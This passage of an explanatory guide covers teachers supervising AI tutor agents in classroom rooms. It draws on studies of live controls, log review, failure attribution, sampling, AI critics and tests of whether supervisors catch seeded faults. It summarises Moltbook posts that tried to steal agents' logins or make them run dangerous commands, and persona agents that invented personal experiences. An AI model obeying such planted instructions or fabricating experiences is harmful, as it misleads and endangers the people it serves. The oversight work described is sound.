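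The teacher can take these steps in any order, and should choose the mildest one that will work before the fault does more harm. If an agent tells too many jokes, she can give it a private instruction and a second chance. If a false rule has entered the notes, she should pause the room before looking for the cause. When she is unsure whether to wait or pause, pausing is usually safer because a pause is easier to undo than a misunderstanding.

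### Resuming after a pause

Restarting room 3 takes some preparation:

1. Delete the false rule from the notes and from any agent's own memory.
2. Discard drafts that the agents wrote before the pause, since they may repeat the rule.
3. Tell the students that the answer is 48 km/h and why, then have them try the trip at 30 and 70 km/h.
4. Ask the tutor agent a similar question where the students cannot see it.
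5. Restart the tutor agent alone and hold its first few messages for approval. The peer agent can follow, and the note-taking agent should come last so that it does not record a new mistake.
6. Write down what happened and look in again after a few minutes.

She should also check the other five rooms for the same rule, because their agents may run on the same model. After muting an agent for posting too often, she can tighten its limit, unmute it and watch its next few posts.

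### ClassAid in a class of 54

*ClassAid* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested live controls in a university programming class. Each student had a separate AI agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as a teaching assistant. The agent answered questions and offered help unasked, for example when a student had done nothing for four minutes or kept repeating an error. It waited at least two minutes between these offers.

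The instructor could set each agent, or the whole class's agents at once, to one of four modes:

- Heuristic: the agent gives hints and asks open questions.
- Technical: it explains the problem and supplies code.
- Auto: it chooses between hints and code. The level of thinking in the student's questions counts for half of the decision, past work for 30 per cent and the type of error for 20 per cent.
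- Silent: it does not respond.

Students could always see which mode was on. The instructor's screen had a card for each student, showing task scores and the current mode. It also had charts of common errors and of which students were asking for answers. It raised an alert when an agent in auto mode gave technical help three times in a row, when a student disliked three replies in one task, or when a student finished a task in under three minutes. The instructor could open the full conversation from the student's card.

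In the trial, 54 graduate students had 50 minutes for two tasks in Vega-Lite, a language for drawing charts. The instructor and two human teaching assistants supervised. They started everyone in heuristic mode and switched to auto mode after ten minutes, because nobody had finished the first task. Once half the class had finished it, they gave technical help to the students who were still struggling. For the second task they went back to heuristic mode.

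The team changed the mode for the whole class eight times. They also read the logs of 46 students, changed the mode individually for 22 and helped five in person. The system raised only 15 alerts, and the team dealt with 12 of them, so they must have found many of these students through the cards and charts.

Some of the most useful interventions had little to do with the agents. When the error chart showed many students making the same mistake, the instructor realised she had left out an explanation and gave it to the whole class. One student was stuck even in technical mode because they had never used an AI tool, so she showed them how to ask it questions. When another student kept asking for answers, she silenced that student's agent. The student asked why, and the two of them talked about the value of independent thinking.

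The students received 1,107 messages from the agents, or about 22 a minute. Three people, each taking 20 seconds to read a message, could have read nine a minute between them. Two instructors later judged replies to a sample of 274 questions. Depending on the rater and the type of help, they found 91 to 96 per cent mostly correct and between 1 and 2 per cent mostly incorrect. (The paper's figure of 94.7 per cent is how often the raters agreed.) At those error rates, roughly 16 to 20 of the messages in the lesson would have been mostly incorrect. None of the three alerts checks whether an agent's reply is correct.

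The alert for disliked replies is also weak, because students rated only about 5 per cent of the messages. In interviews, teachers suggested judging the agent by what students do next. They also found the dashboard's details scattered over too many views, which made it slow to find exactly what a student had asked.

Zhang and colleagues propose that students share supervision with the instructor. Students rated their desire to choose the mode themselves at 5.4 out of 7, and rated the instructor's changes at 4.9 for helping them learn. But only 15 per cent preferred heuristic mode, and one interviewed teacher warned that students might keep choosing technical mode to get answers. The researchers therefore suggest letting students request a change or make a few changes themselves. In the six rooms, a "this doesn't look right" button would be a safer start, because it would bring the teacher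 to the room without giving anyone the solution.

The trial shows that a small team can follow a class and change its agents during the lesson. Because it had no comparison group and lasted one session, it does not show that students learned more. Each agent also talked to only one student, so no mistake could pass from agent to agent.

### A group that went in circles

A conversation can fail even when every message in it is acceptable. In a blog post, Yu, Nielsen and Wegerif describe trials of an "AI moderator", an AI agent that leads online discussions among several students. One group was designing a study and argued at length about methods without agreeing on a research question. The agent answered each question about methods and so helped the group go in circles. The researchers think an experienced teacher would have quickly noticed that the research question was missing.

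An alarm that checks messages one at a time would miss this. The teacher needs to see what the group has decided so far, and a card that still shows "research question: none" after ten minutes would be enough. In this case she should speak in the room, because muting the agent would leave the group just as confused.

The agent did better at other tasks. It invited quiet students to contribute, flagged unfriendly exchanges and paused the conversation in serious cases. Students valued its summaries and time reminders. But it sometimes held separate exchanges with different students when it should have connected their ideas, and its comments at fixed intervals could disrupt the discussion. The post gives no group sizes or error rates, so these results are only a guide to what a teacher might leave to an agent.

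### How flags reach supervisors on a deliberation platform

Moderators must also decide which complaints need a person's attention. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform where groups of typically 8 to 15 people discuss public issues by video. More than 30,000 people took part between 2018 and 2025. No human moderator is present. The software gives each speaker 45 seconds, prompts anyone who has been quiet for about three minutes and keeps the group to its agenda.

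A possible breach of the rules reaches a human supervisor in four steps:

1. The software transcribes the discussion as it happens, scores each contribution for toxicity and checks it against a list of words. Participants can also report one another.
2. If the software suspects abuse, or a participant reports someone as abusive or off-topic, it polls the rest of the room. The person who made the report and the person it concerns do not vote.
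3. The software sends the result to the supervisors as a flag. Reports of technical problems skip the poll.
4. A supervisor reads the transcript or enters the room unseen, and decides what to do.

She can message the participant privately, stop them from speaking for a while, or block them for good. If the whole room has a problem, she can speak, put a message on the screen, or move the discussion to another stage, including back to the start.

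Most of these controls for people have a counterpart for agents. For example, a private message becomes a private instruction, and a temporary ban on speaking becomes a mute. Only students should vote in the poll, because three of the eight participants in each of the six rooms are agents, and they may share the fault in question. A message that suggests a student is at risk should go straight to the teacher without a poll.

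Gelauff and colleagues do not report how many flags were justified or how much abuse the system missed. They cite a randomised trial in Finland in which people's opinions shifted by similar amounts with a human moderator and with the platform alone. Clear turns and a fixed agenda may therefore save a moderator some routine work, but the trial gives little evidence of how well the platform handles abuse.

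### When agents join people's conversations

Muting an agent can also have a downside for the group. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) assigned 221 students to nine four-day online threads about Thanksgiving. Three threads had no AI agents, three had plain agents, and three had agents with personas based on the habits of real Reddit users. Each thread with agents had four, and one of them had a chance to respond after every two student comments.

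| | No agents | Plain agents | Agents with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who received no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Students who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Respondents who thought an AI had taken part | 61% | 66% | 64% |

With the agents present, far fewer students went without a reply, and the students' own posts covered a wider range of ideas. Muting every agent in a quiet room may therefore make it quieter. But with plain agents, students replied to one another about a quarter less, and not many more students posted again in either case. A moderator should watch how often students answer each other, because total posts can rise while students talk less among themselves.

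Students could not tell whether agents were present. In threads without agents, 61 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire still thought an AI had taken part. The researchers had told everyone that AIs might take part but had not labelled the agents. A school should label them, since it cannot expect students to report an agent they mistake for a classmate. The agents with personas used the first person in 94 per cent of their comments, often to describe personal experiences they could not have had. A moderator has good reason to forbid such stories in a classroom.

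The experiment used three threads of each kind and a friendly topic, so it cannot show how agents affect a heated argument. It also did not test a human moderator.

### Moderation at scale on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that resembles Reddit, opened in January 2026 and soon had far more posts than people could read. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments that about 175,000 agents wrote in the site's first 61 days. On 9 February, the agents published 371,221 posts. Reading them all in a day would have taken 86 people working around the clock at three posts a minute. At the same rate, reading the 4.4 million comments from 5 February would have taken about 1,000 people.

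But 62.8 per cent of the posts were short commands for cryptocurrency tokens, mostly for creating them, rather than conversation. On 9 February, these commands made up 96 per cent of posts. Without them, about ten posts a minute remained that day, which four people could have read. Sorting messages by type before anyone reads them can therefore save a moderator more work than reading faster.

Much of the remaining content needed attention. For *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) had a language model classify 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February. It classed 18.3 per cent as harmful:

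- 12.9 per cent were manipulative, for example through false authority or urgency.
- 3.7 per cent were toxic, meaning insulting or hateful.
- 1.5 per cent were malicious, for example attempts to steal login details or make agents run dangerous commands.

The remaining 0.2 per cent had no category. The total is uncertain because the "manipulative" class, where human reviewers disagreed with the model most often, may include harmless posts. The figure for malicious posts is more reliable because a security expert reviewed them. Harmful posts also appeared in ordinary discussions about tools and trading, so moderators could not have contained them by closing a few bad communities.

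A filter for rude language would miss much of this, because a polite post can still contain instructions for an agent to install malicious software. Chakraborty and colleagues found that comments on Moltbook had an average toxicity score of only 0.013, compared with 0.108 for people's comments on Reddit.

Coordinated campaigns add to the volume. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute, which would take a single moderator almost 28 hours to read. Only an automatic limit on posting can stop such a burst in time. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) identifies four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and Li concludes that one person ran all four. The accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in Li's data, but their true share was probably much smaller,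 because Ayan counted more than ten times as many comments on 5 February alone as Li collected in total.

### Who was behind Moltbook's famous episodes

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to claim consciousness, found a religion called Crustafarianism and publish manifestos against humanity. Li used the timing of posts to investigate whether people had prompted the agents. Agents on Moltbook typically wake at fixed intervals of four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their mean. A result below 0.5 suggests that the agent ran by itself, and one above 1 suggests that a person prompted it.

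Of 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5 per cent were below 0.5, 36.8 per cent were above 1 and the rest were in between. Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six famous topics:

| Topic | Timing of the first agent's posts |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular |
| Manifestos against humanity | Mixed |
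| A secret language | Too few posts to tell |
| Agents writing about "my human" | Too few posts to tell |

None of the six episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but Li's claim that they were "overwhelmingly human-driven" is stronger than three cases out of six can support. The timing test can also mislead. An agent that wakes every four hours but does not always post might leave gaps of 4, 12, 4 and 20 hours between posts. It would score about 0.7 and count as mixed, even though nobody had prompted it.

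Li also used a 44-hour shutdown of the site as a check. When the site returned, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This is consistent with human involvement, but the shutdown also left a long gap in the records of agents that posted before and after it, which could make their timing look irregular.

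Li cites other investigations that strengthen the case for human involvement. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several widely shared screenshots to marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook. The phrase "my human" appeared in the site's own instructions to agents. People very probably drove at least some of the famous episodes, but the evidence does not settle every one.

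Ayan says it is impossible to tell from the data whether an agent is autonomous or directed by a person. A moderator can usually act without knowing, because a command that steals passwords or a flood of comments is just as harmful whoever wrote it. Knowing who owns each agent matters more, because muting one of an owner's hundred agents achieves little. In a school, the software should record each agent's owner and every instruction a person gives the agent.

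### How many rooms one person can watch

Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can supervise with this formula:

capacity = neglect time / interaction time + 1

One estimate of how many robots a person can supervise is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus 1. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the person needs to correct it. The 1 counts the robot the person is attending to while the others run alone.

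Suppose the teacher has six rooms, and each can run safely for 6 minutes without her and takes her 1.5 minutes to check and correct. She can manage only 6 / 1.5 + 1 = 5 rooms. With six, a full round takes 9 minutes, so each room waits 7.5 minutes for her to return, 1.5 minutes too long. To manage all six, she would have to shorten each visit to 72 seconds or make the rooms safe for 7.5 minutes.

The formula leaves out waiting time, such as when she reads back through a chat or waits for a student's answer. If this adds 30 seconds to each visit, her capacity falls to 6 / 2 + 1 = 4 rooms.

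It also assumes that she is needed in only one room at a time, but alarms can coincide. The table uses a standard queueing model in which, on average, each room runs for six minutes before its next alarm and each visit takes two minutes. Both times vary at random.

| Rooms | Alarms that come while she is busy | Average wait before she opens the room |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1 minute 11 seconds |
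| 4 | 65% | 2 minutes 5 seconds |
| 5 | 79% | 3 minutes 14 seconds |
| 6 | 89% | 4 minutes 40 seconds |

Even with four rooms, a typical alarm waits two minutes, the longest wait the example's approval gate allows. The screen should therefore show urgent alarms first, even if other rooms have waited longer.

Several of the formula's assumptions also fail for agents built on language models:

- Neglect time is hard to know. A tutor agent can explain well for an hour and then teach a false rule in a single message. The teacher should plan for the shorter times she observes in trial lessons, since the average hides them.
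- A fault may not be visible. An operator can see that a robot has stopped, but a wrong explanation can look just like a right one. The queueing model counts only the faults that raise an alarm.
- Rooms are not independent. If all six teach average speed with the same model, the same mistake may appear in several at once.
- One visit may not solve the problem. The agent may ignore an instruction, or the false rule may return from the notes.
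- Visits vary enormously. Muting an agent takes seconds, but a student at risk may need the teacher for the rest of the lesson.

The ClassAid team had 18 students for each supervisor, roughly as many as three or four rooms of five would hold. Nobody measured what the supervisors missed, so this shows only that the workload was possible.

Three or four rooms is a reasonable starting point for one teacher, and the six rooms need two people. If the teacher is alone, three rooms could talk with their agents while the other three work with the agents muted, and then they could swap. The software can also pause a room when an urgent alarm has gone unanswered for a minute. The students would lose some help, but the agents could not spread the fault further while she was busy elsewhere.

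## Reviewing conversation logs and correcting the agents

A teacher who follows several rooms live will miss most of what the agents write. Reading the logs afterwards gives her time to compare lessons, find where a mistake began and keep the agents from repeating it.

### The review cycle

On Tuesday, the tutor agent in room 5 explains that a car's average speed is the mean of its two speeds if it spends the same time at each. That is correct. On Thursday, it tells a student that a trip out at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h averages 50 km/h, which is wrong. The teacher comes across this message on Friday and works through seven steps:

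1. Choose conversations. She picks some at random and others because of a warning sign.
2. Read them in full, along with whatever the agents read before they wrote.
3. Classify the fault. She can use the same short list as at the approval gate and add "lost in handover".
4. Trace it. Tuesday's explanation was right, but the note-taking agent dropped the condition about equal times when it copied the rule into the notes. The tutor agent read the notes before Thursday's lesson.
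5. Change a rule or prompt. The teacher deletes the false note and tells the note-taking agent to copy the conditions along with every rule.
6. Check the change. She gives the note-taking agent Tuesday's messages again to see whether it keeps the condition, then reads its new notes for two weeks. If she counts faults before and after, she needs enough conversations. A drop from 12 in 40 to 8 in 40 could easily be chance.
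7. Tell those affected. The students in room 5 need the right answer, and whoever reported the fault should hear what changed.

### Tracing a fault through several agents

Researchers call the fourth step failure attribution. *CoLFA* (2026) looks for the decisive error, the earliest wrong step that plays a decisive role in the final failure, and notes that an error may show up some way from where it began. In room 5, the decisive error is Tuesday's note, though it doesn't show up until Thursday.

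*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step more strictly, as the first step after which every possible continuation fails. The false note may not qualify, because the tutor agent could still have noticed on Thursday that the rule doesn't fit a return trip. Both definitions are useful for repairs, because the earlier definition points to the agent that made the mistake and the stricter one points to the last place where a check could have stopped it.

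Sometimes a log doesn't show which agent caused an error. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a task with a limit of a five-minute walk, which the result broke at step 19. The coordinating agent might have left something out at step 14, or the agent searching the web might have neglected the limit at step 16. A teacher who can't tell which agent was at fault may have to change the rules for both.

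It is also possible to blame the right agent for the wrong message, since one agent may speak many times in a transcript. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore scores agent and message identification separately. The teacher can mute an agent without knowing which message was at fault, but usually needs the exact message to decide which rule to change.

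This requires a sufficiently detailed log. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the record of each step includes the agent's input, output and identity, and the step number. Schools are most likely to leave out the input. A log of only posted messages would show Tuesday's correct explanation and Thursday's wrong one, but not that the tutor agent had read the notes in between.

| What the log shows | Where the fault probably began | What to change |
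|---|---|---|
| The first explanation was already wrong | The tutor agent | Its prompt, teaching material or model |
| The explanation was right, but the note was wrong | The handover to the note-taking agent | The rule for writing notes |
| The note was right, but the tutor agent received an old version | The coordinating agent or the software | How notes reach the tutor agent |
| Every agent followed its rule, and the result was still bad | The rules | The rule that conflicts with the others |

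### Three months of log review at Saarland University

Faas and colleagues studied this kind of work for three months in a statistics course at Saarland University, where 159 students used an AI learning assistant for weekly exercises. The eight tutors were advanced students who also held tutorials and graded exercises. Each had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write down how the assistant should have behaved.

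The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. Eight people are too few for statistical tests, so the findings come mainly from what the tutors said.

The researchers sorted these comments by the five characteristics of good work in SMART, an existing model from work psychology: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* had already applied the model to oversight, after four workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each. Most started to regrade everything, then found that this was slow and frustrating and defeated the purpose of using AI. Afterwards, participants asked for a clear role, insight into the AI, a meaningful contribution and contact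 with other people. These wishes closely matched the SMART model, so the paper combined the two into twelve points for designers to consider.

| Characteristic | What it means for a supervisor | What the Saarland tutors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | The work is varied and has a purpose | Repetitive, and meaningful only if it helped students or taught the tutors something |
| Mastery | She understands the AI and her role, and learns how well she is doing | An unclear goal and no visible effect |
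| Autonomous | She can choose how and when to work | Mostly satisfied |
| Relational | She has contact with colleagues and with the people affected | Little connection to students |
| Tolerable | The workload is manageable | Manageable, but of doubtful value |

By the second workshop, all eight tutors called the work repetitive and were still unsure what their comments achieved. They also had no agreed standard. One tutor said writing feedback felt like giving an opinion, and later noticed a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another. Another tutor called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. Over the term, the tutors discussed the reviews less and less in their weekly meetings.

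The tutors had good reason to doubt their influence. The lecturer wanted to judge the quality of their comments before letting them affect the assistant, so the comments changed it only once. In week 9, the researchers turned the most common ones into a new prompt that told the assistant to keep explanations of context short and give less away in its hints. At the same time they added five features to the tutors' screen:

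- A filter let tutors choose conversations, for example by length. Seven of the eight valued this control.
- A page for sharing conversations with other tutors gave them a sense of community. Some had already been sharing anonymised chats through private channels.
- An inbox gave them comments on their own feedback. They wanted these more often.
- A save button let them come back to a chat later. One tutor used it to keep cases for discussion with colleagues.
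- A message function let them correct a student's misunderstanding directly. Students could not reply, and one tutor used it to address the assistant instead.

Between the two workshops, seven tutors' ratings for mastery rose and the eighth's stayed the same. Ratings for how relational the work was stayed the same or fell for all but one tutor, even though the tutors liked sharing chats. Faas and colleagues suspect that the new page made tutors more aware of how little contact they had. Ratings for tolerability fell somewhat, perhaps because the end of term was busy. One tutor noticed that the assistant had changed, but the tutors still couldn't see a consistent link between their comments and its answers. The study does not report whether the answers improved.

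Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can show reviewers where they disagree but not what the assistant should do. Someone in charge of the course has to decide that. For the six rooms, the school could agree on a page of examples before the first review, such as three hints that give away too much and three that do not. The reviewers could then get a short list every fortnight of the changes made because of their comments. These two steps would address the two complaints that the new features did not resolve.

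The study covers eight people, one course and one assistant. The tutors had the new features for only about three weeks, and the features all arrived at once, so their effects are hard to separate. Students talked to the assistant alone, and no fault could pass between agents. The researchers did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so the tutors' ratings show how the work felt, not how well it protected students.

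### How much a sample can find

Together, the eight tutors read at least 40 conversations a week. Suppose that each of the 159 students holds one conversation, two of the 159 contain the same fault, and the tutors read 40 different ones at random. That leaves 119 unread. The chance that both faulty conversations are among them is

119/159 × 118/158 ≈ 0.56

so the tutors read at least one of the two with a probability of about 44 per cent. The chance rises quickly for more common faults:

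| Faulty conversations among the 159 | Chance that the 40 include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 95% |

They would have to read 124 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault that occurs twice. Readers can also miss faults in the conversations they read. If a reader notices only half of them, the 44 per cent chance falls to about 24 per cent.

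Tutors are more likely to find a fault if it persists for several weeks. If two of each week's 159 conversations have the fault and the tutors read a new random sample every week, they have about a 90 per cent chance of reading at least one of those conversations within four weeks. Weekly random reading is therefore a reasonable way to find a lasting fault, but it is likely to miss one that harms a single student once.

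Sampling by risk means reading the conversations most likely to contain a fault. The graders in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* did this when they turned to tests with zero or full points, unusual answers and students about to fail. Nobody compared their choices with a random sample. For the six rooms, good signs of a possible fault would be a new rule in the notes, a very short exercise, or any alert the teacher had no time to deal with live.

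Suppose a filter flags 30 of the 159 conversations, and the tutors read all 30 plus 10 of the other 129 at random. If the filter flags both conversations with the fault, the tutors are certain to read them. If it flags neither, the tutors have only a 15 per cent chance of reading at least one, compared with 44 per cent if all 40 conversations were chosen at random. Risk sampling therefore works well only for faults that someone anticipated.

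Reviewing only the flagged conversations also gives a misleading rate. If 12 of the 30 flagged conversations have a fault, the rate is 40 per cent, but only because the filter picked suspicious ones. If 1 of the 10 random conversations is also faulty, the best estimate for the 129 unflagged conversations is about 13, which makes 25 in all, or 16 per cent. Because the random sample is so small, the true number among the 129 could still be more than 50, so the teacher should combine results from several weeks before she reports a trend.

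Tutors used the Saarland filter to find the most stimulating chats, which made the work more bearable but left the dull ones unread. The software could assign each reviewer two random conversations first and let her choose the other three.

### What summaries show and leave out

Even 40 conversations are a lot for one teacher to read, and many platforms now offer AI summaries. In *AI as a Teaching Partner*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds on the Colleague AI platform with 21 teachers and more than 600 students in Washington state. One condenses a single student's conversation, and the other collects common questions and recurring confusions for a class or one student. Four of the nine authors work for the platform's maker, and the results are the teachers' own judgements.

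Teachers rated more than 140 conversation summaries for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and usefulness. Half received full marks on all five. About 90 per cent were clear, but only around two-thirds got full marks for accuracy, so some clear summaries were not fully accurate. Of the wider reports, teachers most often valued the list of common questions, which showed them what to teach again.

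The summaries contained little useful information about very short messages and had trouble representing students who were frustrated with the AI. Students who mainly tested what the AI could do tended to appear in the summaries as less engaged and in need of academic support. A supervisor looking for the agents' faults would want to read these conversations, because the students may be annoyed for a good reason or may have found a limit of the AI.

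Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, went further and hid the chats from instructors. After each session, a second AI writes a report that sorts the student's questions into types such as planning and troubleshooting, summarizes the session, and lists possible risks, such as asking for direct answers. They gave instructors only the report because nobody has time to read every chat, and because students may stop asking honest questions if they expect a teacher to read them.

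Six instructors and eight students tried the dashboard in a workshop, using data from 230 sessions of an earlier programming class. All six instructors agreed that it was trustworthy, but they could not see the students' exact questions or the AI's answers, so their trust is not evidence that the reports were accurate. The study did not test accuracy. One instructor asked for a way to see the details for students at risk, and another suggested letting students decide how much to show.

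The dashboard has a more basic limit for correcting agents, because its reports describe what the student did rather than what the agents did. A report on room 5 might record that on Thursday the student asked for help with a return trip, received an explanation and finished the exercise. The teacher couldn't tell from it that the explanation was wrong. An AI that shares the tutor agent's mistake could even count the false rule as progress. The teacher should also ask for summaries of the agents' behaviour and, each week, compare a few that look harmless with the full conversations.

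### AI critics as a first filter

Another option is to have AI agents judge the tutor agent's replies and send the doubtful ones to a person. *Hierarchical Pedagogical Oversight* (Sadhu and Dhor, 2025) describes a system that does the judging. Three agents first describe the mathematics and the student's mood and progress. A permissive critic and a strict critic then argue about the reply, while another agent challenges the gaps in both arguments. Three more agents weigh the debate and decide whether the tutor noticed the student's mistake and whether it gave no real guidance (for example, by just handing over the answer), partial guidance or effective guidance.

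On 1,214 middle-school maths dialogues, the system scored 0.845 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-4o, working alone, scored 0.812. When the researchers removed the agent that attacks both sides, the system's score fell to 0.803, so the debate seems to help. The paper's main table lists 89 per cent accuracy on the guidance question, but its detailed counts show 1,026 correct out of 1,214, or 84.5 per cent.

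Those counts also show what a school would gain. People had judged that 431 of the replies gave no real guidance.

| What the teacher reads | Share of all replies | Poor replies she never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the system labels "no guidance" | 37% | 49 of 431 |
| Replies it labels "no guidance" or "partial" | 68% | 8 of 431 |

She misses about one poor reply in nine with the first option and hardly any with the second, but the second requires her to read two-thirds of everything.

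False alarms also add up over a conversation. The system labelled 68 of the 783 better replies "no guidance", or about 9 per cent. If each conversation has eight replies and these errors are independent, about half of good conversations would contain at least one false alarm. A teacher with 157 good conversations would then review about 80 of them unnecessarily. She could limit the extra reading by checking only the flagged reply and the messages around it.

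The critics also answer only the two questions they were built for, and neither question covers a tutor agent that teaches a false rule to a student who has made no mistake. Riahi and colleagues' chatbot tool checks facts more directly, with a button that sends a reply to a separate model for a second opinion. That model may make the same mistakes as the first, so the random sample is still necessary.

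Sadhu and Dhor's system takes about 4.2 seconds per reply, or 70 minutes for 1,000. They consider this fast enough for checking work overnight but too slow for intervening in a live lesson. They did not test whether the system helps human reviewers find more faults.

### Students' consent and privacy

Anyone who reviews logs reads what students wrote, often when the students were confused or upset. In *Can AI Chatbots Provide Coaching in Engineering?*, Qadir, Attique and colleagues (2026) surveyed 75 students and seven faculty members about a coaching chatbot, and between 64 and 71 per cent demanded strict confidentiality. Coaching is more likely to involve personal matters than an exercise on average speed, but students raise them with tutor agents too.

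The eight students who tried the dashboard were more relaxed. They were willing to share the concepts they had asked about and the points they found difficult, but some wanted to keep their exact words, the number of questions they asked and their unfinished ideas private. One warned that using the reports as evidence of plagiarism would turn students against teachers. A school should therefore promise that reviewers will not use the logs for grades, and keep that promise.

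Students may also dislike being flagged for help. *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026) asked students about systems that detect attention or emotion and offer help. One student found it "a little patronising" for a computer to assume that she needed help, and another pointed out that classmates would notice the teacher coming over. Reading chat logs is less intrusive than watching faces, but a teacher who follows up on a log should still do so in private.

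Saarland protected students by showing tutors the full text without names, whereas the dashboard hides the text but shows names and student numbers. A reviewer correcting an agent needs its exact words and rarely needs to know who the student was, while a teacher helping a student needs the name but may need only a summary. A school can separate the two tasks by giving reviewers text with random codes instead of names, as Liu and colleagues did with the logs in their study of teachers' prompts.

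Codes hide students' identities less well in a small group. A teacher with five students in a room will often recognise one from her spelling or a story about her brother, and students type one another's names. A reviewer from another class would be a better choice to read the random sample.

At Saarland, students learned at the start of term that tutors would review their chats, and they could refuse or later withdraw consent. In the Colleague AI pilot, teachers prepared a version of each activity without AI, so that students could opt out without falling behind. The second arrangement suits ongoing supervision better, because if students can use the agents but refuse all review, the sample will leave out their chats and nobody will find the faults in them. It also works better in a shared room, where each log contains five students' messages and one student cannot consent for the other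 four.

Before students first log in, they should know who reads the logs, why, and how long the school keeps them. They should also know that the school will make an exception and match a student's code to a name if a reviewer finds that the student is at risk. Somebody has to be able to do this straight away, and the school should decide in advance who that is.

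## Testing whether supervisors catch what they should

If a teacher approves 99 per cent of the agents' drafts, either the agents are good or she is not paying attention. Suppose the log shows that she rejected ten of 1,000 drafts. If only those ten had a serious fault, she caught them all. But the log would be the same if 50 drafts had a serious fault and she caught only ten of them, letting the other 40 reach students.

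A log without alarms or complaints can mean that there were no faults or that the supervisor missed them. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can properly review, and warn that it can go unnoticed long before a failure gets through. Testing whether a supervisor catches faults requires someone else who knows which messages are wrong.

### What to measure

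| Measure | What to count | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Faults she stopped or corrected, as a share of all faults | Counting only the faults that somebody reported |
| False-alarm rate | Sound messages she wrongly changed or rejected, as a share of all sound messages | Leaving it out |
| Time to intervene | Time from the fault's appearance until she acts | Averaging only the faults she caught |
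| Harm after intervention | What students still suffer from the fault, or from her response to it | Stopping the count when she presses the button |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates noticing a fault from acting on it, and treats monitoring as signal detection, the search for signs of trouble among harmless information. It therefore helps to record both when a supervisor noticed a fault and when she stopped it. If she notices a false rule in 20 seconds but takes four minutes to pause the room, she needs better controls rather than more attention.

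False alarms matter because an intervention can do damage. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests an AI as the supervisor, counts it as a failure when the supervisor lets an agent make a mistake or disrupts an agent that would have succeeded. A teacher's edit can also make a good explanation worse, as some of the physicians' edits did in the medical trial by Vedadi and colleagues.

A supervisor's reason for intervening also matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), another test of AI overseers, records a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the rule the output broke. If the teacher rejects "the average speed is 50 km/h" because it sounds unfriendly, she will probably approve a friendlier version of the same wrong answer.

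Measuring the harm that remains after the teacher acts requires tracking the fault. For errors that are stored and reused, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests measuring how long they stay, how often they are read and whether they are withdrawn. In room 3, that means checking how long the false rule stayed in the notes, how many times the tutor agent read it, and how many students still answer 50 a week later.

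A team of people and AI agents can catch more errors than its human supervisor catches alone. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person working with several AI agents. In three experiments, the person detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the agents' errors. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no scientific sense. A low catch rate for the person can be acceptable if other checks find the rest, but these percentages cover only errors that somebody found.

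### A seeded-fault test

A seeded fault is a known error that a tester places among the agents' outputs. Suppose a colleague prepares 1,000 messages for the teacher, 30 with a seeded fault and 970 that are sound. The teacher catches 21 of the 30 faults and wrongly changes 97 of the 970 sound messages.

Her catch rate is 21/30, or 70 per cent. With only 30 faults, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 52 to 83 per cent. If she catches 24 next term, the improvement could easily be chance. To estimate her catch rate to within about 10 points, the colleague would need roughly 80 faults.

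Her false-alarm rate is 97/970, or 10 per cent. This doesn't sound bad, but sound messages are far more common than faulty ones. If h is the catch rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of messages with a real fault, the share of her interventions that hit a real fault is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Suppose real faults occur in 1 per cent of messages. Of 1,000 ordinary messages, she would stop 7 of the 10 faulty ones and wrongly change 99 of the 990 sound ones. So 7 of her 106 interventions, or about 7 per cent, would address a real fault. The figure is higher in the test, at 18 per cent, because faults are three times as common there.

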